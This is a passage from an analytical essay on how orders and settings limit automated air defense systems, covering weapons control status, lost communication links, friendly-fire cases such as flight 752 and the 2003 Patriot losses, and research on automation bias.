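If states accepted a limit on duration, it would probably change orders more than equipment. A navy could comply by requiring the captain to renew automatic mode at every watch, without adding a timer to Phalanx. Checking compliance would be difficult, because a gun in automatic looks the same from outside as one on hold, and navies keep the logs secret. The limit could still help the crew, because the next watch officer would have to ask whether the reason for switching the mode on still applied and whether any friendly aircraft were returning.

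## Orders from higher command and the self-defense exception

A firing mode governs one gun, ship or battery, but a single order from a theater commander can change what every air defense unit in a region may fire on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) contains the public US rules for such orders. Some details may have changed in a newer edition, which came out on April 6, 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

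The joint force commander, who runs the whole campaign, normally appoints an area air defense commander, who writes the air defense plan and can divide the region among regional and sector commanders. Defending a camp against rockets and mortars is the ground commander's job, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019). A trailer-mounted Phalanx may therefore be under base command while the Patriot battery next to it is under theater command.

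### Weapons free, tight and hold

The broadest of these orders is the weapons control status, which has three settings in US usage:

| Status | What a crew may fire on | A silent, unidentified aircraft passing 10 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | May not fire unless someone declares it hostile |
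| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a direct order | May not fire without an order |

A commander can set a different status for each kind of target, such as hold for helicopters, tight for jets and free for drones. Under US Army doctrine, subordinate commanders may impose a stricter status on their own units but not a looser one.

How strict "tight" is depends on the definition of "hostile", which the joint force commander approves and can change during a campaign. Suppose that on Monday a track counts as hostile only if it has attacked someone or is emitting a missile's radar signals. After a raid that night, the commander adds any aircraft that leaves the enemy coast below 1,000 m without an IFF reply. On Tuesday the status is still "tight", but crews may now fire on nearly everything off that coast that "free" would have allowed.

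Crews can also identify aircraft by whether they follow the airspace rules, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff call procedural identification. Crews assume that an aircraft on the right route at the right height is friendly, and may assume that one breaking the rules is hostile if nobody has positively identified it. They may therefore mistake a friendly pilot for an enemy if he has a damaged jet and a dead radio and takes the shortest way home. Planners are supposed to provide a procedure for bringing back aircraft that cannot identify themselves, but it helps only pilots who know that their equipment has failed.

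### Zones for missiles and zones for fighters

Commanders also divide the airspace so that fighters and missile batteries do not have to coordinate during a fight. In a missile engagement zone, missile batteries engage targets and friendly fighters normally stay out. In a fighter engagement zone, fighters engage targets and the batteries normally hold their fire. Both may fire in a joint engagement zone, which requires much better identification because a battery cannot assume that friendly jets are elsewhere. Planners can open and close zones at set times and add minimum-risk routes for aircraft coming home.

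A zone is weakest at its edges. Suppose a fighter chases an enemy at 250 m/s toward a missile zone with a 5 km buffer. The fighter crosses the buffer in 20 seconds. If word of the chase takes 30 seconds to reach the battery, the fighter is 2.5 km inside the missile zone by the time the crew hears about it. The Joint Chiefs recommend a dedicated line between neighboring sectors for such handoffs. They also advise routing friendly aircraft beyond the range of weapons that gunners aim by eye, because those gunners often cannot tell where a boundary runs.

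### Who may call a track hostile, and who may order fire

US doctrine separates three powers. Identification authority covers labeling a track. Commit authority covers preparing an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept an aircraft or telling a battery to track and target it. Engagement authority covers approving the shot. A joint force commander may let a sector commander commit forces but keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior unit does not escalate the conflict by accident.

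The separation between readying launchers and firing them depends on the equipment. It failed in April 2003, when an order to ready Patriot's launchers caused a launch.

Software can also label the tracks. Aegis and Patriot have automatic identification functions, which the Joint Chiefs warn can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or "inadvertent protection for the enemy". If a crew combines automatic identification with automatic engagement, the computer both declares the track hostile and fires on it. "Weapons tight" is then a much weaker safeguard than it sounds, because no person has to judge the track at either step.

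Another method, formation assessment, assigns one aircraft's identity to the others flying with it. This saves time against a large raid, but one wrong label can put a whole flight of friendly jets at risk.

### Self-defense without asking

Unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, according to the Joint Chiefs. Units may do so under every control status, including hold, without asking permission first. But the force must be proportionate, and a crew with enough time should try to calm the situation.

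The rules are less clear about whom a unit may defend. The Joint Chiefs count defending other US forces nearby as self-defense. The US Air Force warns that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others" and leaves the question to a campaign's special instructions. This matters a lot for a battery, because an incoming missile is often aimed at the airfield or city the battery protects. On the narrowest reading, the crew could defend its own radar without permission but would need permission to defend the airfield.

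A crew watching a display also has to infer "hostile intent", largely from a track's label and path. If the label is wrong, as the Tornado's was in 2003, the self-defense exception can allow the crew to fire when its commanders never intended to permit it.

The right of self-defense has also been less permanent in practice than in doctrine. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot crews after the losses of 2003 applied even to self-defense, so the crews had to rely on others for protection.

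### What a lost link removes

A higher headquarters can control its batteries in two ways. Under centralized control, it assigns each target, and a battery should not fire without an assignment. Under decentralized control, the normal method, the headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. A battery that hears nothing may therefore carry on, but its crew cannot tell from the silence alone whether headquarters has no objection or the link has failed.

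US Army doctrine also provides for autonomous operation, in which a unit that has lost all contact controls its own engagements under the existing rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs describe decentralized procedures as key to air defense when communications are poor. Both approaches leave decisions to a crew that lacks much of the information it needs, as the isolated Patriot battery did in 2003.

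A small calculation shows how much the outside check may be worth. Suppose headquarters catches 90 percent of crews' mistaken decisions to fire while the link works, and that the link is down 5 percent of the time. If crews make such mistakes equally often in both conditions, the share of wrongful shots that occur with the link down is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

About a third of the wrongful shots would thus occur in the twentieth of the time when the link is down. The real share could well be higher, because links tend to fail during attacks and an isolated crew probably makes more mistakes. Even a working link helps only if someone uses it and someone listens. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, cease-fire calls went unheeded.

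### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on January 8, 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defenses were on alert for a US response. At 6:12 a.m., a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, almost an hour late. Within a few minutes, a Tor unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at it, about half a minute apart. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot down the plane.

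Tor is a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radars, missiles and crew on one tracked vehicle, so the crew can detect, track and engage an aircraft without outside help. This independence is useful if an enemy has destroyed the headquarters, but dangerous if the radio has merely failed.

Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board gave the official account in a July 2020 report and again in its final report of March 2021. After moving the vehicle, the crew failed to realign its radar with north, which left an error of 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit, at a bearing of 143 degrees, but appeared at 250 degrees, as if approaching from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The operator then launched without an order to fire, which the unit's procedures did not allow when the center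 could not be reached.

The misalignment explains part of the mistake, because it made an airliner leaving a known airport look like an object arriving from somewhere else. But turning the whole picture by 107 degrees changes only directions, not the target's distance, height or speed, or whether it is approaching the vehicle. Flight-tracking data put the airliner at about 7,900 feet above sea level and 275 knots (141 m/s), still climbing. A cruise missile of the kind Iran feared would typically fly at about 245 m/s, close to the ground.

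The time pressure is also hard to reconcile with these figures. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guard's aerospace force, said that the operator took the airliner for a cruise missile at a distance of 19 km and had ten seconds to decide. An aircraft flying at 141 m/s needs more than two minutes to cover 19 km, and even a missile flying at 245 m/s would need 78 seconds. The crew had to leave time for its own missile to reach the target, but the target's speed alone still doesn't seem to explain a limit of ten seconds.

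Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, did not accept the Iranian report as a full explanation. Its Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran described what happened but not why. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It placed much of the responsibility above the crew, on the civil and military authorities who had kept the airspace open during the alert and had not warned airlines. Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, criticized inconsistencies in Iran's explanations.

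These critics could not test the account properly because Iran controlled the evidence. Its civil investigators depended on the armed forces for information about the launch, and the armed forces had an interest in blaming one crew. In April 2023, the Iranian judiciary announced that a court had sentenced the Tor commander to 13 years in prison and nine other people to shorter terms. The court found that the commander had fired without permission, which is consistent with the official report but does not independently confirm it.

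If the account is true, Iran already had a rule that forbade the crew to fire after losing the link. But the rule applied only to the crew, and the vehicle still allowed them to launch. If the account is false and the crew was free to fire when cut off, the order itself was at fault. In either case, the authorities could have protected the airliner much more simply by grounding civil flights for a few hours.

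### The three F-15Es over Kuwait

The US Air Force lost three F-15E jets over Kuwait on the morning of March 2, 2026, two days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. In the first US statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and described simultaneous attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. *Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) notes that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait named the unit responsible.

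Early rumors blamed a ground-based system such as Patriot. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three F-15Es, citing three people familiar with initial reports, according to The War Zone (TWZ). *Hornet Downs Eagles*, in EurAsian Times, quotes a US official who told the newspaper that one pilot had launched three missiles. Newdick (2026) wrote in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* that an unconfirmed video seems to show the F/A-18 close to one of the F-15Es, probably using a heat-seeking missile.

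The two versions do not necessarily conflict, because militaries count fighters among their air defenses. But no public final finding had settled the matter by early December 2026. Valduga wrote in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), that the misidentification was still not fully explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, cited only Central Command's statement of March 2.

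On December 6, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses (Toropin 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The article also reported that an American aircraft had fired on a US F-16 two days earlier. The Pentagon announced it would now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the Kuwaiti case is very weak evidence about automated defenses, because a pilot chose to fire each missile, probably within sight of the target, and no preset envelope selected the jets. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. The former pilot also suggested that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that hard to believe. If a controller did make that mistake, the failure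 lay in identification and engagement authority. If a battery fired instead, its firing mode is still unknown.

The case may be more useful as evidence about alliances, because a US theater commander cannot assume that an allied pilot works under the same orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that partners can differ subtly in the terms and procedures they use to authorize fire. Everyone over Kuwait also had good reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six Americans at a base there the day before.

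### Making an order bind the machine

Most orders from higher command bind only the crew until someone enters them as settings in the system's software. A zone is easy to convert because a computer can store its corners, heights and times. Weapons control status converts fairly well because the software can block automatic fire on any track not labeled hostile, although the label may be wrong. "Hostile intent" can be converted only into a list of measurable signs that someone has chosen beforehand.

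A lost link narrows what a battery can do only if the battery's permission to fire expires by itself. Suppose headquarters sends an encrypted signal every 30 seconds, and the launcher follows the current status as long as the signals arrive. After two minutes without one, the launcher switches to hold and engages only targets inside a small self-defense envelope. In this invented example, the envelope might cover only targets that fly faster than 200 m/s, stay below 300 m and are predicted to pass within 500 m of the battery.

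Flight 752 would have failed the tests on speed and height, and the misaligned radar would not have affected either test, because neither depends on knowing where north is. But the two-minute delay could be a weakness. If the link had failed only moments before the airliner appeared, the old permission would still have been in force, unless the status required approval for each shot.

The obvious objection is that an enemy could disarm the battery by jamming its radio. Attackers often go after communications first, so a sudden silence is itself some evidence of an attack. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 percent, and that the link fails in 60 percent of hours with an attack but only 2 percent of hours without one. Once the link fails, the chance that an attack is under way rises to

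(0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23

A crew is therefore sensible to treat the silence as a reason for alarm, but the silence doesn't help it identify which track is hostile. If there are 20 tracks on the display, one may be an attacker and the other 19 airliners and returning jets. Being isolated also makes the crew less able to pick out the attacker.

The self-defense envelope therefore has to leave the crew a real chance of surviving. The envelope described above would not cover a slow drone, a steeply diving missile, or a bomber attacking from high altitude. Designers could add a second set of conditions for ballistic missiles aimed at the battery or the place it protects, since these arrive too quickly for the crew to wait for a radio repair, and few aircraft move like them. They could also give the crew an override switch behind a breakable seal, with a recorder to log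 when it is used. A frightened crew might still break the seal, but doing so would make it aware that it was acting without permission.

Some threats would still get through, and whether that is acceptable depends on who else is flying. At the front, with no civil traffic and friendly aircraft kept well away, a commander could reasonably give a battery on hold wide permission to fire. Near an open international airport, the battery should lose its authority to fire on anything that could be an airliner, even though this exposes the crew to some attacks. A crew on hold can still switch off its radar and move, which gives it some protection against anti-radiation missiles but does not protect the place it was guarding.

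## How limits widen during service

An order entered as a setting stays in force until someone changes it. Meanwhile the threats, crews and equipment change, so a defense can end up firing on things that nobody decided it should target. Crews may loosen a setting to deal with a new weapon and never tighten it again. Operators may get so used to approving the computer's recommendations that they no longer reject any. The permission to fire may also stay the same while the radars and data links it depends on get worse.

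### Settings loosened for drones

Designers built most air defense radars to find jets and missiles, which are fast and usually give a stronger echo than a small drone. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone is propeller-driven and cruises at about 50 m/s. A minimum target speed of 200 m/s excludes it, and a minimum echo strength suited to jets may also exclude it until it is very close.

FPRI's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025) explains that drones fly low, so they stay below the radar horizon until they are near their target. US forces needed "a couple of iterations" to work out where aircraft defending Al Tanf, a US base in Syria, should wait for them. After an attack there, the first shootdown went well but the next did not. The forces involved had done little testing against such targets.

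If the radar tests closing speed, the minimum speed may have to be well below the drone's own speed. A drone flying at 50 m/s on a course 80 degrees off the direct line to the radar closes at only 9 m/s, and many birds fly faster than that.

Accepting weaker echoes has a different cost. In the simplest case, a radar's detection range R follows

R ∝ (σ / T)^(1/4)

where σ measures how large the object appears to the radar and T is the weakest signal the computer accepts. Suppose a drone reflects a hundredth as much as a jet. A radar that finds the jet at 60 km then finds the drone at about 19 km. Halving T extends that to about 23 km, but random electrical noise also passes the lower threshold more often. The chance that it does so in any one measurement is roughly e^(−T/N), where N is the average noise power. If T is 13.8 times N, the chance is one in a million, and halving T makes it one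 in a thousand. The crew gets 19 percent more range and a thousand times as many false detections.

The computer can discard most of this noise by waiting until several echoes form a consistent line. That does not remove birds, which are real objects on fairly steady courses. The table below gives invented figures for the tracks that approach a base each day and meet every condition except IFF:

| Minimum speed | Objects the change adds | Harmless tracks per day | Attack drones per day |
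|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | (starting point: fast jets) | 2 | 0 |
| 40 m/s | Helicopters, light aircraft, landing jets, larger friendly drones | 52 | 5 |
| 10 m/s | Birds, small drones of both sides | 452 | 6 |

With the minimum speed set at 40 m/s, about 91 percent of alarms are false. Lowering it to 10 m/s, the lowest setting, catches one more attacker a day but adds 400 false alarms. If an operator needs a minute to check each track, the checks at that setting take more than seven and a half hours a day. IFF can clear most of the helicopters and jets, but birds and some light aircraft and small drones have no transponders. A friendly drone is the hardest case because it may match a hostile one in speed, size and height.

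Slow targets at least leave the crew more time. By the horizon formula used at the start, a ship's radar 15 m above the sea could detect a drone flying at a height of 50 m from about 45 km away, if the echo were strong enough. At 50 m/s, the drone would take 15 minutes to arrive. Even if the weak echo cut the detection range to 10 km, the crew would have 200 seconds. A lower speed threshold is therefore a poor reason to switch on automatic fire against a single drone, although 20 drones arriving together at that shorter range would leave the crew only ten seconds for each.

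The fighting in the Gulf in 2026 put commanders under very strong pressure to loosen settings. Iran began its attack on the United Arab Emirates on February 28. *Iran’s Shahed retaliatory drone attacks raise new C-UAS questions for defence planners* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026) reports that the country's defense ministry had counted 541 drones by March 1, more than three times the number of ballistic missiles. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) found that Iran's drones were much harder to detect and defeat than its missiles and scored more than twice as many hits. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) concluded from the first week that drones had become central to air campaigns, partly because they are cheap enough to keep up the pressure. A commander who reads these findings will worry far more about missing a drone than about a false alarm.

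Ukraine has instead added acoustic sensors. A source quoted by Space War said that Ukraine had acoustic detectors across the country and interceptor drones that brought down Shaheds cheaply, and that the Gulf had nothing similar. Because microphones pick up engine noise, they can tell a drone from a bird without any change to the radar's threshold. They are less useful for identification, because a light aircraft also has a noisy propeller engine.

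Cheap interceptors could also remove a restraint on firing. According to the same source, Gulf states were using missiles costing several hundred thousand dollars each against drones. Under the cost comparison used for Iron Dome, if $5 million of damage is at stake, a $300,000 missile is worth firing when the chance that the track is hostile exceeds 6 percent. For a $3,000 interceptor, the threshold is 0.06 percent. At that price, a crew has almost no financial reason to check whether a track is a bird or somebody else's drone.

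No public source gives the thresholds that crews used before and after these campaigns. Navy officers have described tailoring ships to the speeds of Houthi weapons and updating software against drones, but they have not said whether anyone reversed the changes when a ship left the Red Sea. The evidence that drones push crews to loosen settings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the settings stay loose.

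Some loosened settings are still likely to stay loose. An officer who raises the minimum speed may be blamed for the next drone that gets through, but won't have to explain leaving it alone unless the defense hits a friendly aircraft. If a different setting is loosened on each of five deployments, and crews restore the old setting after 80 percent of deployments, the chance that at least one change is still in place afterward is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A commander could reduce this risk by giving every loosened setting an expiry date and requiring the next crew to justify keeping it.

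### Approval that excludes nothing

An operator's approval is one more condition that a track has to meet, and it makes the envelope smaller only if operators sometimes refuse. If operators at first reject 90 percent of the computer's mistaken recommendations, and habit and trust later lower that to 10 percent, the number of mistaken shots rises ninefold even though no setting has changed.

Major General Michael Vane suspected something like this after the Patriot losses of 2003. He thought the operators showed a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the air defense branch had reached that point. A team including Hawley spent most of the summer and fall of 2004 on the question. They read the documents of the official inquiries, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defense, and watched crews train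 and operate. They used this material to build a causal model of the two shootdowns.

In this model, designers automated whatever they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody worked out in detail what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for Patriot's known classification errors, but nobody tested that assumption. Training was largely rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. By 2003, in this account, crews were accepting the computer's labels with little question because the Army had taught them to.

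The team wrote that this happened "by degrees". Engineers added automation in steps over 25 years to cope with harder threats, and the operator's job changed from controlling engagements to supervising a computer. The Army's methods for evaluating operators stayed much the same. When Hawley and his colleagues reviewed about 20 years of earlier assessments, they found that human errors like those of 2003 had begun to appear in test results. Evaluators had tended to dismiss them as training problems to fix later, but most were never fixed.

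This study has weaknesses. Vane thought the incidents had been almost inevitable and asked how that came about, which presupposed part of the answer. The team had two shootdowns to explain and no comparison group of crews who had faced a similar false label and refused to fire. Much of the inquiry evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check how well the model fits it. Hawley also had a stake in the result, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A senior warrant officer on the Army's own inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003.

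A later test of Post-Deployment Build 6, the postwar software release, provided better evidence. Simulated friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it, such as lost or wrongly combined tracks, were still "all-too-frequent". That makes it harder to blame the two shootdowns on unlucky crews. But the test crews had not met their training objectives either, and Hawley's team had warned that this would compromise the results. The errors may have come from the software, the training or the basic division of work between people and computer, and the test could not distinguish among these causes.

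The paperwork afterward shows how a known problem can become normal. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units still mostly left out the human problems.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is sometimes wrong and with adding oversight of firing decisions. But training courses had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require a person to approve each shot. He was no longer sure that any amount of training would be enough, because people are very bad at watching a screen for hours and then intervening correctly within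 a minute.

Hawley still thinks a mass ballistic missile attack clearly requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little can also lose the battle. He recommends that crews build trust case by case, by practicing on hard problems where the computer is sometimes wrong.

### From Patriot to air defense in general

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) extends the argument beyond one American system. It catalogs the automated features of 28 air defense systems from around the world, then examines four systems involved in shootdowns. The cases are Iran Air flight 655, the Patriot losses, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

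Bode and Watts conclude that human control has lost meaning because the systems are often too fast and complex for operators to think a decision through, and because operators have less to decide after decades of tasks being handed to computers. They argue that militaries have come to treat this reduced role as appropriate without saying so. They call this an emerging norm and worry that it will undercut negotiations on autonomous weapons, because states may take existing practice as proof that human control is already sufficient.

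They propose that an operator needs a working knowledge of how the system selects targets and where it fails, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the computer's choice. The crew near Camp Doha in 2003 fell short on all three. On Gettysburg the captain kept the formal power to decide, but the new watch did not know that IFF was failing. A navy could check for such gaps before a watch begins, so these conditions are more practical than a general demand for "human control".

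The case for a worldwide norm is weaker. Bode and Watts chose their four systems because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases don't show how often operators elsewhere caught a mistake. A catalog of features shows what a system can do, but not how crews use it. A norm that nobody states is also hard to disprove. Two of the cases don't fit well with an explanation based on gradual automation. The captain of the Vincennes might have held fire if he had relied only on Aegis's data, and Iran says the operator who shot down flight 752 launched without permission. Bode and Watts could rightly reply that a person who decides on bad information in a few seconds has little real control, but better displays and more time would address that problem without reducing automation.

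*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) argues almost the reverse. Montgomery, a US Navy commander writing at the Naval War College, thinks policy-makers overestimate both the time available and the quality of human judgment. The paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission and turned off the launch key, as was standard in peacetime, and supersonic missiles hit the ship seconds after the alarm.

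The story's timing is plausible. At Mach 3, or about 1,000 m/s near the sea, a missile crosses the 23 km from the radar horizon in 23 seconds. The hypothetical crew at the start had about 26 seconds just to classify, identify, judge and decide. But the story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, or of how many airliners an automatic setting would endanger in years without one. Montgomery also wants automation to be predictable and its decisions traceable, which Hawley would presumably welcome. They disagree about which error is more urgent, and the answer depends heavily on whether the crew expects a fight.

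### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

Vane also based the request on the rate of friendly fire. Hawley reports that 2 of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, were friendly fire.

With a sample of only 11 engagements, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for 2 errors runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, crews would make two or more mistakes in 11 engagements about one time in 40, and if it were at the top, they would make two or fewer equally rarely. The interval also assumes that the engagements were independent, although the batteries shared software, training and much of the same crowded airspace. The 18 percent figure is good evidence of a serious problem in that campaign, but it doesn't reliably estimate Patriot's error rate in general.

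The Red Sea fighting allows a rough comparison. The US Navy has not published a full count of its engagements there, but in January 2025 it disclosed how much ammunition its ships had fired since October 2023, including about 220 air defense missiles and 160 five-inch shells. Assuming crews fired an average of two missiles at each target, the missiles alone would represent about 110 engagements. Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, hitting one. Those two would be 1.8 percent of the 110 engagements, with an interval from about 0.2 to 6.4 percent.

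Taken at face value, the gap between Patriot's rate and the Navy's is probably more than luck. If the four friendly engagements had been distributed at random among all 121 engagements, two or more would have been among Patriot's 11 only about 4 percent of the time. But one crew, on Gettysburg, fired both of the Navy's shots within about a minute because of the same false belief, so they hardly count as two separate trials. The Navy's rate also depends on the number of missiles assumed per target.

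A larger problem is that this share, like the share of false library matches, depends on how many enemies appear. Had Iraq fired 100 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, and had Patriot engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2 percent, but friendly pilots would have been no safer. The Houthis attacked for more than a year, so the Navy's mistakes are divided by a large number of engagements. A fairer measure would divide mistakes by the number of friendly flights within range. For Patriot that was about one loss in 20,000 flights, but there is no equivalent public figure for ships in the Red Sea.

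Both counts also leave out mistakes that did not lead to a launch. The 18 percent excludes the Patriot that locked on to an F-16 in 2003, and the Navy's rate excludes the third jet that Gettysburg targeted. These near misses would be especially useful for detecting a slow change, because they are more common than shootdowns and a commander could track them monthly.

### Permission that outlasts the sensors

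The 2026 fighting in the Gulf also shows how quickly the equipment that a limit depends on can be degraded. According to JINSA, Iranian strikes on major radars and their links to interceptor batteries weakened the region's detection and warning network. Christoph Bergs, an air power analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, saw "a deliberate targeting pattern" against radars, communications, air bases and aircraft, as reported in The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026).

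Losing a radar can change which objects appear to meet the orders for firing, even though the orders stay the same. Suppose a rule allows fire on anything predicted to pass within 1 km. In the earlier example, an error of 5 m/s in sideways speed shifted the predicted passing distance by about 200 m at 10 km. If the battery loses a second radar that had been improving its tracks, and the error grows to 15 m/s, the shift is about 600 m. An aircraft that would pass at 1.5 km could then appear to be inside the limit, and a missile that would pass at 500 m could appear to be outside it. The damage therefore makes the defense both more dangerous to friendly aircraft and easier to penetrate.

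Conditions that depend on a missing signal only get wider, as the IFF faults on Gettysburg showed.

Crews could detect some of this decay by checking sensors against aircraft they already know about. If 20 friendly aircraft are in range and each normally answers IFF with a probability of 98 percent, the chance that three or more fail to answer at once is under 1 percent. When that happens, the crew's equipment is a much more likely cause than several bad transponders, and the software could suspend any automatic rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility. The check requires another source of friendly aircraft positions, so it won't work if Link 16 has failed as well.

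Most of the harm that JINSA describes, however, came from weapons that got through the defenses. The damage to radars in the Gulf is therefore strong evidence that engagement limits can lose the sensors they rely on in wartime, but not that batteries then shot down more friendly aircraft.

### What the Gulf defenses hit

The early record against ballistic missiles was very good. The Emirati defense ministry reported that, of the 165 missiles detected by March 1, the country's defenses destroyed 152 and the other 13 fell into the sea. These are a combatant's own figures from the first days, but they suggest that the defenses were working well against the targets they were designed for.

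The friendly losses are harder to connect to automation. Johnson, a defense technology analyst, listed the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait among the problems regional air defenses had while struggling to detect drones. But if a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot them down, as reported, no battery's speed threshold was involved. In June, Iranian pilots said on state television that they had caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters to attack Camp Buehring, a US base in Kuwait, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. The pilots had a motive to claim credit, but if the flight took place, Kuwait's defenders had to look for hostile jets among friendly ones and could not safely have excluded all jets from attack.

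Another aircraft, this time an American one, also brought down the US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, according to the US military's preliminary assessment. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) called the assessment the military's first public explanation of the loss. The loss followed several drone and missile threats to shipping and US forces, Toropin reported, and the full investigation was still under way. The National (2026) mentioned in March that defenders had mistakenly targeted other US aircraft as well, but gave no details of the weapons involved.

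According to Dawn's *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026), an explosion in Bahrain on March 9 tore through homes and injured 32 people, including children, and both Bahrain and the United States blamed an Iranian drone. But Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with moderate to high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighborhood when the explosion happened. They noted the absence of drone debris.

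That finding does not establish why the battery fired or whether it was in automatic mode. The battery may have chosen a valid target. The danger to the houses would then have come from the interceptor's path, which limits on the target do not control. The same gap endangered sailors aboard Iwo Jima in 1989. If commanders let Patriots engage more low targets near cities, they also accept more explosions close to homes, even when every track is correctly identified.

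### Limits that people tightened, or widened openly

Limits can also tighten during service. The Air Force restricted Patriot crews' authority to fire after the losses of 2003, and Hawley found similar restrictions still in place 14 years later.

Some widening was also deliberate, such as using Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds in 1991, setting Iron Dome to high sensitivity in 2018 and updating Aegis for drones. An officer can later check whether the stated reason for a deliberate change still applies, which is much harder if no one recorded the change.

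Even an openly made decision can be the start of drift. The case for automatic mode in 1991 concerned ballistic missiles, and the decision was sound for that purpose. Hawley writes that there were already anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, caused by classification and identification errors. The Army still came away very confident. It then relied more on the mode while reducing its crews' experience and training, so the conditions that had made the original decision safe no longer held.

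The long gaps between accidents are the most reassuring evidence. No US ship or ground battery in automatic mode is publicly known to have shot down a friendly crewed aircraft since April 2003. That is more than 23 years, but the hours spent in automatic mode matter more than the years elapsed. If US defenses had been in that mode 5 percent of the time, the record would cover about 14 months of use, much of it perhaps in places with few friendly aircraft nearby. The services could settle the question by publishing, from their logs, the total hours in automatic mode and the number of friendly aircraft that came within range, which would not reveal any thresholds.
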